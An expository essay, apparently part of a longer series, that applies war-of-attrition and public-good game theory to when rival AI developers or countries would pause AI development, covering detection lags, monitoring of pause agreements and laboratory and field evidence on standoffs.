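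Only the exponential equilibrium favours the lab that wants the pause more. A developer known for worrying about safety should therefore expect its rivals to wait for it to pause first, unless they have reason to think it cannot or will not stop.

Li applies the model to security on the Mekong. In October 2011, attackers killed the crews of two Chinese cargo ships on the river. Until then, China had mostly left Thailand, Laos and Myanmar to deal with the region's drug trade. Within months it was leading joint patrols. In Li's account, the attack visibly raised the value China might place on security there, so China became the party that acts at once. A developer whose own model had just caused a serious accident might be in a similar position.

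The case is only weak evidence for the model. Almost any theory would predict that a country does more about a danger after its own citizens die. The model also predicts that the neighbours would hold back because they expected China to act, and Li offers no evidence that they held back for that reason.

### Three or more labs

With three labs, each is indifferent between conceding and waiting if the other two together concede at the rate it requires. Suppose a middling lab, which values the pause at 2.5, joins the keen lab and the lukewarm lab, and all three know each other's values. The keen lab requires a combined rate of 0.2 a year from the other two, the middling lab 0.15 and the lukewarm lab 0.1.

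The three requirements add up to 0.45, which counts each lab's concession rate twice. The three rates therefore sum to 0.225, and each lab's own rate is 0.225 minus the combined rate it requires of the others.

| Lab | Value of the pause | Rate it requires from the others | Its own concession rate | Chance that it concedes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 3 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 11% |
| Middling | 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 33% |
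| Lukewarm | 2 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 56% |

For *n* labs, the sum of the required rates is divided by *n* − 1 instead of 2. The lab that wants the pause most is again the least likely to pause first. Wang finds the same pattern when the parties compete for a prize. In his example, three firms share a market with room for only two, and they lose 3, 4 and 5 per period while they wait. The most efficient firm, which loses the least and would earn the most afterwards, has a 52% chance of being the one to leave, while the least efficient has a 14% chance.

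Not all three labs have to be active in a standoff, however. If the lukewarm lab waits, the other two can play the two-party equilibrium, in which they concede at a combined rate of 0.35 a year. The lukewarm lab needs a rate of only 0.1 to make waiting worthwhile, so it prefers to wait for as long as the standoff lasts. At least two labs must be active, because a lab has no reason to wait if no other lab is likely to concede.

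In this example, any two of the labs can be active, or all three. Kambe shows that when everyone is known to be able to concede, the theory doesn't determine which of them are active, when another joins in, or which one concedes at the start with some probability. The standoff lasts 2.9 years on average if only the keen and middling labs are active, and 4.4 years if all three are.

Sometimes the three-way version is impossible. Suppose the labs value the pause at 3, 2 and 1.5, and so require the others to concede at combined rates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. The lab that values it at 2 can't concede faster than 0.05, or the lab that values it at 1.5 would never concede. Likewise, the lab that values it at 1.5 can't concede faster than 0.1. Their combined rate is at most 0.15, but the lab that values the pause at 3 needs 0.2 to keep waiting. That lab must therefore be one of only two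 active labs or concede at once.

There is again only one equilibrium if, as in Kambe's model, each lab has some chance of being unable to concede. If that chance is 1% for each of the first three labs, with values of 3, 2.5 and 2, the keen lab concedes at the very start with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, it and the middling lab each wait for the other to concede, while the lukewarm lab has no intention of conceding for the first nine years. The standoff has less than a 1% chance of lasting that long.

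The lukewarm lab still matters, because without it the keen lab would concede at the start with probability only 0.68. A third active lab would slow the later stages of the standoff, which most discourages the keen lab from holding out because it loses the most by delay. In a more lopsided group, where one lab values the pause at 4 and two value it at 2, the keen lab is certain to concede on the first day if it is able to.

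This result assumes that a keener party is at least as likely as a less keen one to be able to concede. Kambe defends the assumption by arguing that whoever values the outcome most has the best reason to make sure it can act. For example, a developer that wants a pause might avoid contracts that oblige it to keep training larger models. If a less keen lab were much more likely than the keen one to be able to pause, it could pause first.

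### Immediate suppliers and delayed entrants

Li finds a similar sequence when values are private. At most one party has a chance of conceding at the very start. At least two are active from then on, and others may become active one after another.

Suppose three labs might value the pause at anything up to 4, 3 and 2 respectively. The first lab concedes at once if its value is above 3, which has a 25% chance. Otherwise, it and the second lab wait for each other, conceding at a combined rate that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 a year. The third lab needs a rate of no more than 0.1 to keep waiting, even if its value is 2, so it never concedes in the first 2.9 years. After that it may concede too, and the other two slow to a combined rate of 0.1, just enough to leave a lab with a value of 2 indifferent between conceding and waiting.

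The third lab might care a good deal about a pause and still stay silent, because it sees two rivals that are likely to act before it needs to. An outside observer could easily mistake that silence for indifference.

In Kambe's model, every party that can concede does so by some finite date, and a keen party may stop being willing to wait before the others do. Li's model has no such date, because a lab that finds the pause barely worth going first for may take any length of time to concede.

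### Does a larger group wait longer?

Each additional lab might end the standoff by pausing first, but it also gives the other labs someone else to wait for. In the exponential equilibrium, the second effect is stronger, so the standoff lasts longer on average. With two identical labs whose break-even wait is six months, the first concession takes an average of three months. Under Wang's formula, it takes four months with three such labs and 5.4 months with ten. The average never exceeds the six-month break-even wait.

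With private values the two effects can cancel out. Suppose again that every lab's value is spread evenly between 0 and 4. A lab that values the pause at 3 waits 1.2 years with one rival, 2.4 years with two and 10.6 years with nine. But having more labs also makes it more likely that one has a value close to 4 and acts early. Li proves that in this case the expected loss doesn't depend on the number of labs. On average, they lose a quarter of the pause's value because it comes late or never.

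That quarter is what a lab gives up by going first, divided by the highest value any lab could place on the pause. For other distributions, the formula becomes exact only as the group grows without limit while its mix of members stays the same. In a large group, someone then concedes at the rate that leaves the keenest possible member indifferent between conceding and waiting, whatever the other members are like. If one kind of developer might value the pause at 8 instead of 4, the loss falls to an eighth, even if few developers in the group are of that kind.

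Li reports that Bliss and Nalebuff found a version of this for identical people with private costs. In their model, delay disappears in a very large group if someone might be able to supply the good at no cost. That is unlikely to help with AI, because a company that would lose nothing by stopping is probably not building anything the others need it to stop. The large-group result is also at best a rough guide to AI because there are only a few leading developers.

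### When one developer's pause is not enough

All of these versions of the public-good game assume that one concession is enough to produce the shared benefit. Kambe states this explicitly and also assumes that everybody benefits equally no matter who concedes. This fits a village that needs only one person to repair its bridge. But when one AI developer pauses, the others are still developing AI, and the pause can produce the shared benefit only if they then stop too.

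When one lab pauses first, only one other has to follow if there are two labs, but four have to if there are five. If each of those four has a 90% chance of following, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is only 66%. Even labs that intend to follow may wait until they detect that the first lab has paused.

Doubts about whether a first stop will lead to a full pause lengthen the standoff, up to a point. Suppose that, in the example of the keen lab and the lukewarm lab, a first stop succeeds only 60% of the time and otherwise discredits the idea for good. The prospect of a pause is then worth 1.8 to the keen lab and 1.2 to the lukewarm lab. The rates they require of each other fall to 0.08 and 0.02 a year, and the average standoff lengthens from 3.3 years to ten.

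If the chance is 40%, the lukewarm lab will never go first, because it would lose 1 for an expected gain of 0.8. The keen lab knows this, so it has no reason to wait. Its own expected gain from going first is 1.2, which exceeds the loss of 1, so it pauses immediately. If the chance is below one in three, the keen lab won't go first either.

The effect of a pause also depends on which developer stops. A pause by the leader probably reduces the danger more than a pause by a company that is a year behind, and it gives the others more room to catch up. Wang allows each party's prize to depend on who concedes. Suppose a leader and two followers each lose 1 a month by waiting. The leader gains 4 if either follower concedes first. A follower gains 10 if the leader concedes first, but only 2 if the other follower does. In the exponential equilibrium, the leader concedes at a rate of 0.075 a month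 and each follower at 0.125. If a pause by the leader were worth 20 to the followers instead of 10, the leader's rate would halve. The leader becomes less likely to stop as its pause becomes more valuable to its rivals, by the same logic that gave lab A its advantage.

A pause might instead need several developers to concede before anyone benefits. In *The Generalized War of Attrition*, Klemperer and Bulow (1999) studied contests in which *K* firms must drop out and the rest win prizes. If firms stop paying the costs of competing once they drop out, the *K* − 1 firms with the least to gain leave immediately, even though no firm knows how much the others value a prize. If a pause needed three of five labs to stop, two would therefore stop on the first day, and the other three would hold out until one of them stopped.

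Wang explains the intuition. Suppose each of a lab's rivals has a 1% chance of stopping tomorrow. If one more stop is needed, waiting another day gives the lab a reasonable chance of winning. If two are needed, any given pair has only a one in 10,000 chance of both stopping tomorrow, but waiting harms the lab just as much, so a lab that plans to stop soon anyway does better to stop now. In Wang's own version, where everyone knows the stakes, *K* − 1 parties can also stop immediately, but they need not be the weakest.

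Developers that pause would save money on computing but would still be exposed to whatever the others build. *The Generalized War of Attrition* also covers the opposite extreme, in which firms that have given up keep paying in full until the contest ends, as they may when an industry is choosing a technical standard. In that case, when each firm gives up depends neither on how many must do so nor on what the others do. There is no early rush to stop, and a pause that needed three labs would take longer to arrive than one that needed two. A developer that fears a catastrophe more than it minds the expense of racing is closer to this case, because pausing early would leave most of its burden in place.

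## Pauses that rivals cannot see at once

The standoffs described so far end as soon as one lab pauses, because its rivals see it happen. A real pause might be hard to see, because a lab that stops training its next model can keep selling its current ones and keep its data centres busy serving customers. Rivals that never saw the training would have trouble telling that it had stopped.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when such news travels slowly. Two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and each keeps earning from the technology it has already built.

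### Why instant detection limits the race

Suppose one firm has paused and the other is deciding whether to follow. If the second firm carries on, its profits grow at, say, 50% a year, but it risks losing all of them in a disaster. Carrying on therefore pays only while the disaster rate is below 50% a year. If that rate starts at 5% a year and grows exponentially at 50% a year, it reaches 50% after 4.6 years.

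The race can't continue beyond that point if each firm sees at once when the other stops. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will follow immediately, because continuing is no longer worthwhile even against a rival that has stopped. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, so neither has a reason to wait. Fudenberg and Koh also show that the race goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it. In this example the two limits coincide, so both firms stop after 4.6 years in every equilibrium.

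Instant detection therefore removes the stake, since the second firm stops in the same instant as the first.

### How a detection lag creates a stake

Now suppose that news of a rival's stop reaches a firm after a random lag. If the detection rate is *ω* per year, the average lag is 1/*ω* years. When the news arrives, the firm learns that the rival has stopped but not when it did. Before then, the firm cannot tell whether the rival is still racing or has recently stopped.

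As in any pause standoff, the firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues, but here that lasts only until its rival learns of the pause. During that lag, the rival competes against a firm that has stopped improving, so each firm would rather stop second. In the earlier examples the stake was given, but here it comes entirely from the lag.

The main example in the paper keeps the disaster rate constant and uses four numbers, with a year as a convenient unit of time:

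- *r* = 0.1, the rate at which firms discount future profits
- *λ* = 1, the disaster rate, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year of racing
- *α* = 0.5, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits
- *β* = 0.25, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them

The disaster rate is already twice *α*, so the race has reached its ceiling on the first day. Both firms would stop at once if each could see the other do so. (These numbers break a condition stated in the paper, that *r* must exceed *α* − *β*. The values below don't depend on it, because they are finite whenever *λ* exceeds *α*.)

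For a firm that earns $1 billion a year, stopping together is worth 1/*r*, or $10 billion. Racing forever is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*), or $1.18 billion. Stopping alone, with a rival that never finds out, is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* + *β*), or $0.74 billion. With a detection rate of *ω*, the formulas for the two positions in between become

stopping first: 10 − 12.5/(*ω* + 1.35)

stopping second: 10 − 5/(*ω* + 0.6)

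where a firm that stops second carries on beside a rival that has just stopped, until the news arrives.

| Average detection lag | Value of stopping first ($ billion) | Value of stopping second ($ billion) | Stake ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.18 | 2.50 | 1.32 |
| 2 years | 3.24 | 5.45 | 2.21 |
| 3 months | 7.66 | 8.91 | 1.25 |
| 1 month | 9.06 | 9.60 | 0.54 |
| 1 week | 9.77 | 9.90 | 0.14 |

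With a lag of fifteen years, stopping first is worth exactly as much as racing forever. That corresponds to a detection rate of 1/15, which comes from the general formula

*ω* = *rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*)

At lower rates, racing forever is an equilibrium. If each firm expects the other to race until it hears of a stop, neither wants to stop first, and disaster is certain. There are also equilibria in which both firms stop. At higher rates, both firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium.

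The threshold rises if progress is more profitable or the firms are more impatient, and it falls if the technology is more dangerous. Surprisingly, it also falls if a rival's progress does more damage to a firm's profits, because a firm that stops suffers this damage only until its rival learns that it has stopped, while a firm that races forever suffers it forever.

Fifteen years is a very long lag for a race in which disaster strikes after one year on average. A firm that stops has only about a 6% chance of its rival finding out before the disaster, but stopping is still worth trying because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing on. If the disaster rate were only slightly above 0.5 per year, the critical lag would be five years, which is still long. At these profits, slow detection alone is unlikely to make endless racing self-sustaining, though it can still delay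 a pause.

Fudenberg and Koh put a limit on that delay. If detection is fast enough, the expected time that the firms race beyond the ceiling is at most a fixed multiple of the detection lag in every equilibrium. The limit is loose. With the example's numbers, it applies once the average lag is below 20 days, and it allows an average of about five months of extra racing with a lag of one week and about two weeks with a lag of one day.

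### The break-even wait under fast detection

A closer estimate comes from treating the situation as an ordinary war of attrition. When detection is fast, Fudenberg and Koh approximate the prize for outlasting the rival, which is the stake, as (*α* + *β*)/(*rω*). Joint delay costs each firm (*λ* − *α* + *β*)/*r* per year. They don't calculate a break-even wait, but dividing the first expression by the second gives

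*v*/*c* ≈ (*α* + *β*)/(*λ* − *α* + *β*) × 1/*ω*

With the example's numbers, the fraction equals 1, so the break-even wait is about one detection lag. If the lag is a month, the firm that earns $1 billion a year has about $625 million at stake and loses $625 million for each month that both firms keep racing.

This estimate is rough because it assumes a rival is still racing until news of its pause arrives. If the wait is about as long as the lag in the news, it is quite likely that the rival has already stopped but the news hasn't arrived.

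The paper gives both firms the same payoffs, so it doesn't test which of two unequal firms holds out longer, but the estimate can be extended to that case. Suppose lab B has the example's numbers, but lab A's own progress raises its profits at only 25% a year. A's break-even wait is then half a detection lag and B's is a full lag, the same two-to-one ratio as in the basic example. In the exponential equilibrium, A would win two times in three. But if each lab had the same small chance of never conceding, B would be more likely to win.

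Faster detection changes neither of these answers, because it shortens both break-even waits by the same proportion. But it makes the answers matter less, because the standoff ends sooner. With a detection lag of one month, the first concession in the exponential equilibrium comes after about ten days on average.

The lags themselves can also be unequal. One lab might publish its training plans while the other says nothing. Going first is then cheaper for the open lab, because its rival soon finds out. Under the same approximations, a lab's break-even wait is

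[(*λ* + *β*) × (the rival's lag in noticing its stop) − (*λ* − *α*) × (its own lag in noticing the rival's stop)] / (*λ* − *α* + *β*)

Suppose two labs have identical payoffs, but news of a pause takes one month to reach the rival if the open lab pauses and two months if the secretive lab does. The open lab's break-even wait is then about ten days and the secretive lab's about eighty. So a modest difference in openness can produce very unequal stakes between otherwise identical labs. Outside the exponential equilibrium, the open lab would usually pause first, which gives labs that want to win the standoff a reason to stay secretive.

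### A rival that may never stop

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be one that never concedes. An ordinary firm can then reach a pause in two ways. It can stop first and hope that its rival follows, or both firms can stop on an agreed date without waiting for proof.

Faster detection makes pausing first more attractive, because an ordinary rival follows sooner. But it also makes an agreement to pause on a set date more tempting to break. A firm can break the agreement by continuing until it confirms that its rival has stopped, and the sooner confirmation arrives, the less the firm loses by waiting.

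Suppose each firm sees only about an 8% chance (odds of 0.09) that its rival is ordinary, and a 92% chance that its rival never stops. Stopping when the rival never does costs the firm $0.44 billion compared with racing on, so the expected loss from that possibility is $0.40 billion.

If the detection lag is four years, waiting for confirmation costs the firm $5.9 billion if the rival is ordinary. The chance of that is 8%, so the expected cost is $0.49 billion. This exceeds $0.40 billion, so the firm keeps to the agreed date. If the lag is two years, waiting costs $4.5 billion, or $0.38 billion in expectation, so the firm waits and the agreement fails. Going first isn't profitable at that lag either. If the lag is six months, going first brings an expected gain of $0.42 billion, and the firm stops without any agreement.

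In this example, faster detection therefore first eliminates the pause and then restores it. The agreed date stops working when the lag falls below 2.3 years (a detection rate of about 0.43), and pausing first becomes worthwhile when the lag falls below about seven months (a rate of about 1.79).

Fudenberg and Koh distinguish three zones of trust for each lag. The table gives the boundaries between the zones as the chance that a firm's rival is ordinary.

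| Average detection lag | Low trust: every equilibrium races until disaster | Medium trust: both racing forever and stopping at once are equilibria | High trust: racing forever is not an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Below 7% | 7% to 30% | Above 30% |
| 2 years | Below 9% | 9% to 17% | Above 17% |
| 15 months | Below 11% | 11% to 13% | Above 13% |
| 6 months | Below 8% | None | Above 8% |
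| 1 month | Below 5% | None | Above 5% |

High trust makes endless racing between two ordinary firms unlikely, though it doesn't guarantee a quick pause. If the lag is a month and each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is ordinary, the probability that two ordinary firms race forever is at most 0.3%.

Faster detection stops doing harm once the average lag is below about thirteen months. There is then no middle zone, and further improvement only reduces the trust that a pause requires. Some trust is always necessary, because even with instant detection, every equilibrium is a race to disaster if the chance that the rival is ordinary is below about 5%.

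These thresholds are low because the example assumes so much danger. Even a firm with little trust in its rival has little to lose, since continuing to race would probably end in disaster within a couple of years. If the disaster rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the minimum trust needed with instant detection would rise to 13%. Two labs that see the danger as smaller or more distant would need to trust each other more.

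### Danger that continues after a stop

The example also assumes that stopping removes the danger. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh instead let the disaster rate stay where it was when the last firm stopped, as it might if existing systems were themselves dangerous. Stopping then only prevents the danger from growing. The disaster rate in the example is constant, so stopping would achieve nothing and neither firm would ever want to stop. Labs that agree about how dangerous AI is could therefore still disagree about pausing if one thinks the danger comes from training new models and the other thinks it comes from existing ones.

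A permanent stop is also a strong assumption. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down, pause and restart whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and a disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of that research. The firms can therefore keep pace with safety research instead of stopping permanently.

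Suppose joint racing would raise both firms' profits by 8% a year, and safety research advances at half the speed of racing. If racing carries an effective disaster rate above 4% a year, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing forever, but they may still race. When firms base their plans only on the current state of technology and safety, racing is the only one of the two that is an equilibrium at low risk. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, and racing stops being one only at high risk.

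In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. A longer lag lets a firm that secretly speeds up build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the arrangement more tempting and restraint harder to sustain.

### How long detection can take during a pause

Once both sides have paused, monitoring has to catch a secret restart. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much time there is to do so. In its scenario, two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. Unlike the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, each country would most like to advance while the other pauses, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

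If the follower cheats, it needs twelve months to catch up with the paused leader, even though it started only six months behind. About 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source runs out as the gap closes. The leader can respond by restarting its own programme, but it must do so before the follower overtakes it.

The leader's time to respond shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later can therefore do its secret research faster, even though the gap in capability has not changed.

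The countries' payoffs determine how much monitoring is needed to deter cheating. In the example, a country gets 2.5 if both comply and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If inspectors catch it in time, the race resumes and it gets 1.0. Cheating is unattractive if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%. When inspectors have less time, they must work faster to keep that chance constant, and monitoring costs more.

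| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Average time in which inspectors must find a violation | Cost of monitoring to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 |

Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement before paying for monitoring, because it gets 2.5 instead of the 1.0 it would get from a race. It will therefore pay at most 1.5 for monitoring. The cost of monitoring reaches that limit in month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither country would be willing to pay for it.

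The last workable date for an agreement is earlier if the leader responds more slowly. It is month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, and month 10.9 if it needs two. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the date to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. The countries can also agree to do the same amount of safety research and verify it. In the example, this makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, which extends the date to month 25.5.

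When rivals are more alike, the follower catches up sooner. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up 4.4 months after the pause starts. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in Gan's main example, and that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Leading American developers probably resemble this case more than the main example, though the model describes governments rather than companies.

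Unequal stakes shorten the agreement if they favour the leader. In the main example, each country expects half of the control over AI after a contested race. If the leader could expect 60% instead, the last workable date would fall from month 18.9 to month 2.9, because the follower would gain less from cooperating and more from cheating. If the leader expected only 45%, the date would move to month 25.7. Most people would expect an effect in this direction, unlike the one in the exponential equilibrium.

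Gan acknowledges that the dates depend heavily on the chosen inputs. They also rest on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself. In the underlying simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. In that case, cheating is worthwhile only if the follower can use its temporary lead. Monitoring just strong enough to deter a rational government would still miss 68% of attempts by a government that cheated anyway.

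The leader's threat to restart must also be credible. The payoffs above assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the simulation gives 80%. At that level, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower from cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement can support itself only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

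## Evidence from experiments, markets and a past moratorium

We could test the exponential equilibrium directly if we could observe enough standoffs. It predicts that when both sides know the stakes and what each loses by waiting, the side with the shorter break-even wait will win more often. Unfortunately, in most experiments and field studies, each side knows only its own losses from waiting. For those standoffs, theory usually predicts, as common sense does, that the stronger side will win.

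### Standoffs with private costs in the laboratory

Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, ran a war of attrition with students in Mannheim. Two players competed for a prize of 100 points, worth half a euro. As a clock ran on their screens, each paid a private cost per second until one of them pressed a button to give up. In the main version, the cost ranged from 2.2 to 4.4 points a second. Most sessions lasted 24 rounds. Of the 282 participants, 188 played with the clock, and the rest committed in advance to a maximum bid, some of them in a related auction.

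The players had equal stakes and differed only in how fast they lost points while waiting. A player who lost 2.5 points a second had a break-even wait of 40 seconds, and one who lost 4 had a break-even wait of 25. The equilibrium formula predicted that the first would be willing to hold out for 65 seconds and the second for only five.

In Hörisch and Kirchkamp's experiment, players with lower costs held out longer, but nearly everyone gave up too soon. When a clock was running, players planned to hold out for about 18% less time than predicted. Those who committed in advance fell short by about 8%, which could be due to chance. Hörisch and Kirchkamp had expected the opposite, because people usually bid too much in similar contests. Collusion doesn't seem to explain the result, since players who met a new opponent every round behaved the same way, and behaviour changed little with practice.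 Risk aversion would shorten hold-outs, but it doesn't obviously explain why the shortfall was larger with a running clock.

Oprea and colleagues tested the market-exit game, in which two firms' private running costs make both their stakes and their waiting costs unequal. They recruited 190 students and paired them afresh in each of 20 rounds. (They report 3,800 contests, but that many players make only 1,900 pairs, so they seem to have counted each contest once per player.)

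In the last ten rounds, the higher-cost firm left first in 76% of contests and the lower-cost firm in 18%. The other 6% ended at random before either left. When the two firms' costs were far apart, the higher-cost firm left first almost every time. The median exit time matched the prediction exactly, but the design gave reliable timings only for firms in roughly the upper two-thirds of the cost range. If the most patient players gave up too soon, as they did in Mannheim, this experiment might not have revealed it.

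Oprea and colleagues also varied the chance of meeting a firm that profits even while it shares the market, and so has no reason to leave. That chance was about 2% in half the sessions and 14% in the others. Contests ended sooner in the 14% sessions, as Fudenberg and Tirole's theory predicts. But part of the difference came from the experiment's design, because those sessions also had more firms with costs so high that they should leave at once.

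Players lost money by waiting in half the sessions, and in the other half they gave up money they could have earned outside the market. They behaved much the same in both. This mildly supports applying the model to a pause, where part of what developers give up by waiting is a safety benefit they don't yet have.

### Volunteering with known payoffs

Players in both experiments didn't know each other's costs, so neither experiment tests the exponential equilibrium. *Volunteering a Public Service* (Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman, 2001) came closer to testing it. It studied groups of three players who had unequal payoffs and knew each other's payoffs. The members of a group could all gain if one of them coordinated the rest at a private cost.

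In the theory behind this design, the game has a time limit and many equilibria, but only one is subgame perfect. In that equilibrium, the player with the most to gain volunteers immediately, because the others would rather wait for the end than volunteer once the limit is near. In the exponential equilibrium for three parties, by contrast, the player with the most to gain is the least likely to volunteer.

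Neither prediction fit the results well. According to Oprea and colleagues, the player who should have volunteered did so only 41% of the time, compared with 33% if one of the three were picked at random. Groups also waited much longer than the theory allows. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that people couldn't predict what the others would do and tried to maximize their expected payoff given that uncertainty. They report that this explanation generally fits the data well. If so, the players knew everyone's payoffs but still lacked the accurate knowledge of each other's expectations that the exponential equilibrium requires.

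In a simpler game, the volunteer's dilemma, everybody decides at the same moment. Suppose somebody is drowning and only one of three bystanders can swim. In the mixed equilibrium, the swimmer is the least likely to jump in, for the same reason that the lab with less at stake holds out longer. In 1993, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann conjectured that, among real people, those with less to lose by volunteering would instead volunteer more.

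The evidence on this is mixed. In some experiments, low-cost players have done nearly all the volunteering. But *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* reanalyses Diekmann's data, adds new experiments and rejects his conjecture as a general rule, although in some versions most of the low-cost players did volunteer more often. So the counterintuitive pattern can't be ruled out among real people.

### Does a player's own stake matter?

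In the exponential equilibrium, a lab's concession rate depends only on its rival's stake and waiting cost. Experiments on matching pennies test the same principle in a game where timing plays no part. Two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the opponent wins if they differ.

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt had people play matching pennies games only once. A win was worth 80 and a loss 40, except that the researchers varied the matcher's payoff when both players chose heads. In equilibrium, the matcher should choose heads half the time whatever that payoff is, because those odds leave the opponent indifferent between heads and tails.

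| Matcher's payoff if both choose heads | Matcher chooses heads: predicted | Matcher chooses heads: observed | Opponent chooses heads: predicted | Opponent chooses heads: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The matchers clearly responded to their own payoffs. Their opponents behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but possibly for a different reason. An opponent who expects the matcher to be drawn to the 320 payoff should choose tails, as should one who follows the equilibrium.

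In a pause standoff, these two reasons would have opposite effects. Suppose lab A's stake rises and both labs know it. In the exponential equilibrium, A gives in at the same rate as before and B becomes more stubborn. But if A behaves like the matchers, A becomes more stubborn. If B expects this, it should give in sooner, and A's higher stake would help A win.

In 1995, Jack Ochs had found a weaker effect of the same kind among people who played similar games many times, so experience seems to reduce the effect without removing it. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) confirmed that choices in a range of these games differ systematically from the equilibrium odds. A model that combined noisy choices with risk aversion explained the data very well.

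Matching pennies should be a favourable setting for mixed strategies because its only equilibrium is a mixed one. If people's own payoffs sway them even there, those payoffs will probably sway them in a standoff too, where the players could also settle on an equilibrium in which the weaker side gives in at once.

### Noisy choices

Logit equilibrium is a way to model players who usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. If holding out is worth *G* more to a lab than conceding, the lab concedes with probability

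1 / (1 + e^(*G*/*μ*))

where *μ* measures the noise. When *μ* is close to zero, the lab almost always picks the better option, and when *μ* is very large, it practically tosses a coin. It is an equilibrium because each lab works out *G* from the other's actual odds, mistakes included.

In a simplified standoff, lab A has a stake of 5 and lab B has a stake of 10. Each decides once whether to concede now or hold out for two months. A lab that holds out loses 2 either way, but wins its stake if the other lab concedes. A lab that concedes gets zero. A's expected gain from holding out is therefore 5 times the probability that B concedes, minus 2, and B's is 10 times the probability that A concedes, minus 2.

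| Noise, *μ* | Equilibrium in which B usually gives in | Equilibrium near the mixed one | Equilibrium in which A usually gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A concedes 0%, B 100% | A concedes 20%, B 40% | A concedes 100%, B 0% |
| 0.5 | A concedes 0.3%, B 98% | A concedes 19%, B 54% | A concedes 98%, B almost never |
| 1 | None | None | A concedes 88%, B 0.1% |

Without noise, the game has the same three kinds of equilibrium as the full standoff, and in the mixed one the lab with less at stake is again less likely to give in. With enough noise, only the intuitive equilibrium remains, in which the lab with less at stake gives in. The chance that a rival will concede by mistake is a reason to hold out, especially for a lab with a large prize. Because B's prize is twice A's, this gives B more reason to hold out than A.

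At *μ* = 1, a lab that expects to be $100 million better off by holding out does so only about 2.7 times as often as it concedes. That may be too much noise for a company's most important decision of the year. At *μ* = 0.5, all three equilibria remain, so whether noise rules out the counterintuitive result depends on the value of *μ*, which nobody has measured for AI developers.

*The war of attrition with noisy players* (Goeree, Anderson and Holt, 1998) applied the same idea to standoffs in which players choose how long to fight. Myatt remarks that the logit equilibria in this line of work respond in a "sensible" way when the players' circumstances change.

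### Cinemas and strikes

Real standoffs are harder to interpret than laboratory ones because we see when the loser gave up but not how long the winner would have continued. *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2023) identifies further obstacles: the models have many equilibria, applied work often ignores visible differences between the players, and payoffs change unpredictably.

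Takahashi (2013), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, studied American cinemas from 1949 to 1955, when television was taking away their customers. A cinema in a shrinking market might stay open at a loss, hoping that a competitor would close. Takahashi extended Fudenberg and Tirole's two-firm model to markets with several firms, and estimated the cinemas' payoffs from differences in how fast television spread and how many cinemas each market had at the start.

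If the model is right, this method can estimate what staying open was worth to the cinemas. It can't test whether the exponential equilibrium would have described their behavior better, because the model assumes that costs are private and that the weaker cinema leaves first.

Strikes provide a better test. *Wage Strikes in 1880s America* (Geraghty and Wiseman, 2007) begins with nearly 1,800 coal miners in Ohio's Hocking Valley who went on strike in June 1884 against a wage cut. The owners thought the miners couldn't hold out for long and spent the first two weeks just waiting for them to submit, but the miners held out for almost ten months.

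Geraghty and Wiseman used a federal survey to compile data on 1,108 strikes over wages in the early and middle 1880s. In 11 strikes (1%), the firm permanently replaced all the strikers, so the strike never really ended. Geraghty and Wiseman therefore assume a small chance that a side will never yield, which leaves a single equilibrium.

Workers were more likely to win if unskilled jobs in the area paid well or the strike began in spring or summer, and less likely if local unemployment was high. They also did better if a larger share of the workforce walked out or the firm's output was more valuable. In each case, a higher cost of waiting hurt the side that bore it. Geraghty and Wiseman note that the effect should reverse when both sides know the costs, as it does in the exponential equilibrium.

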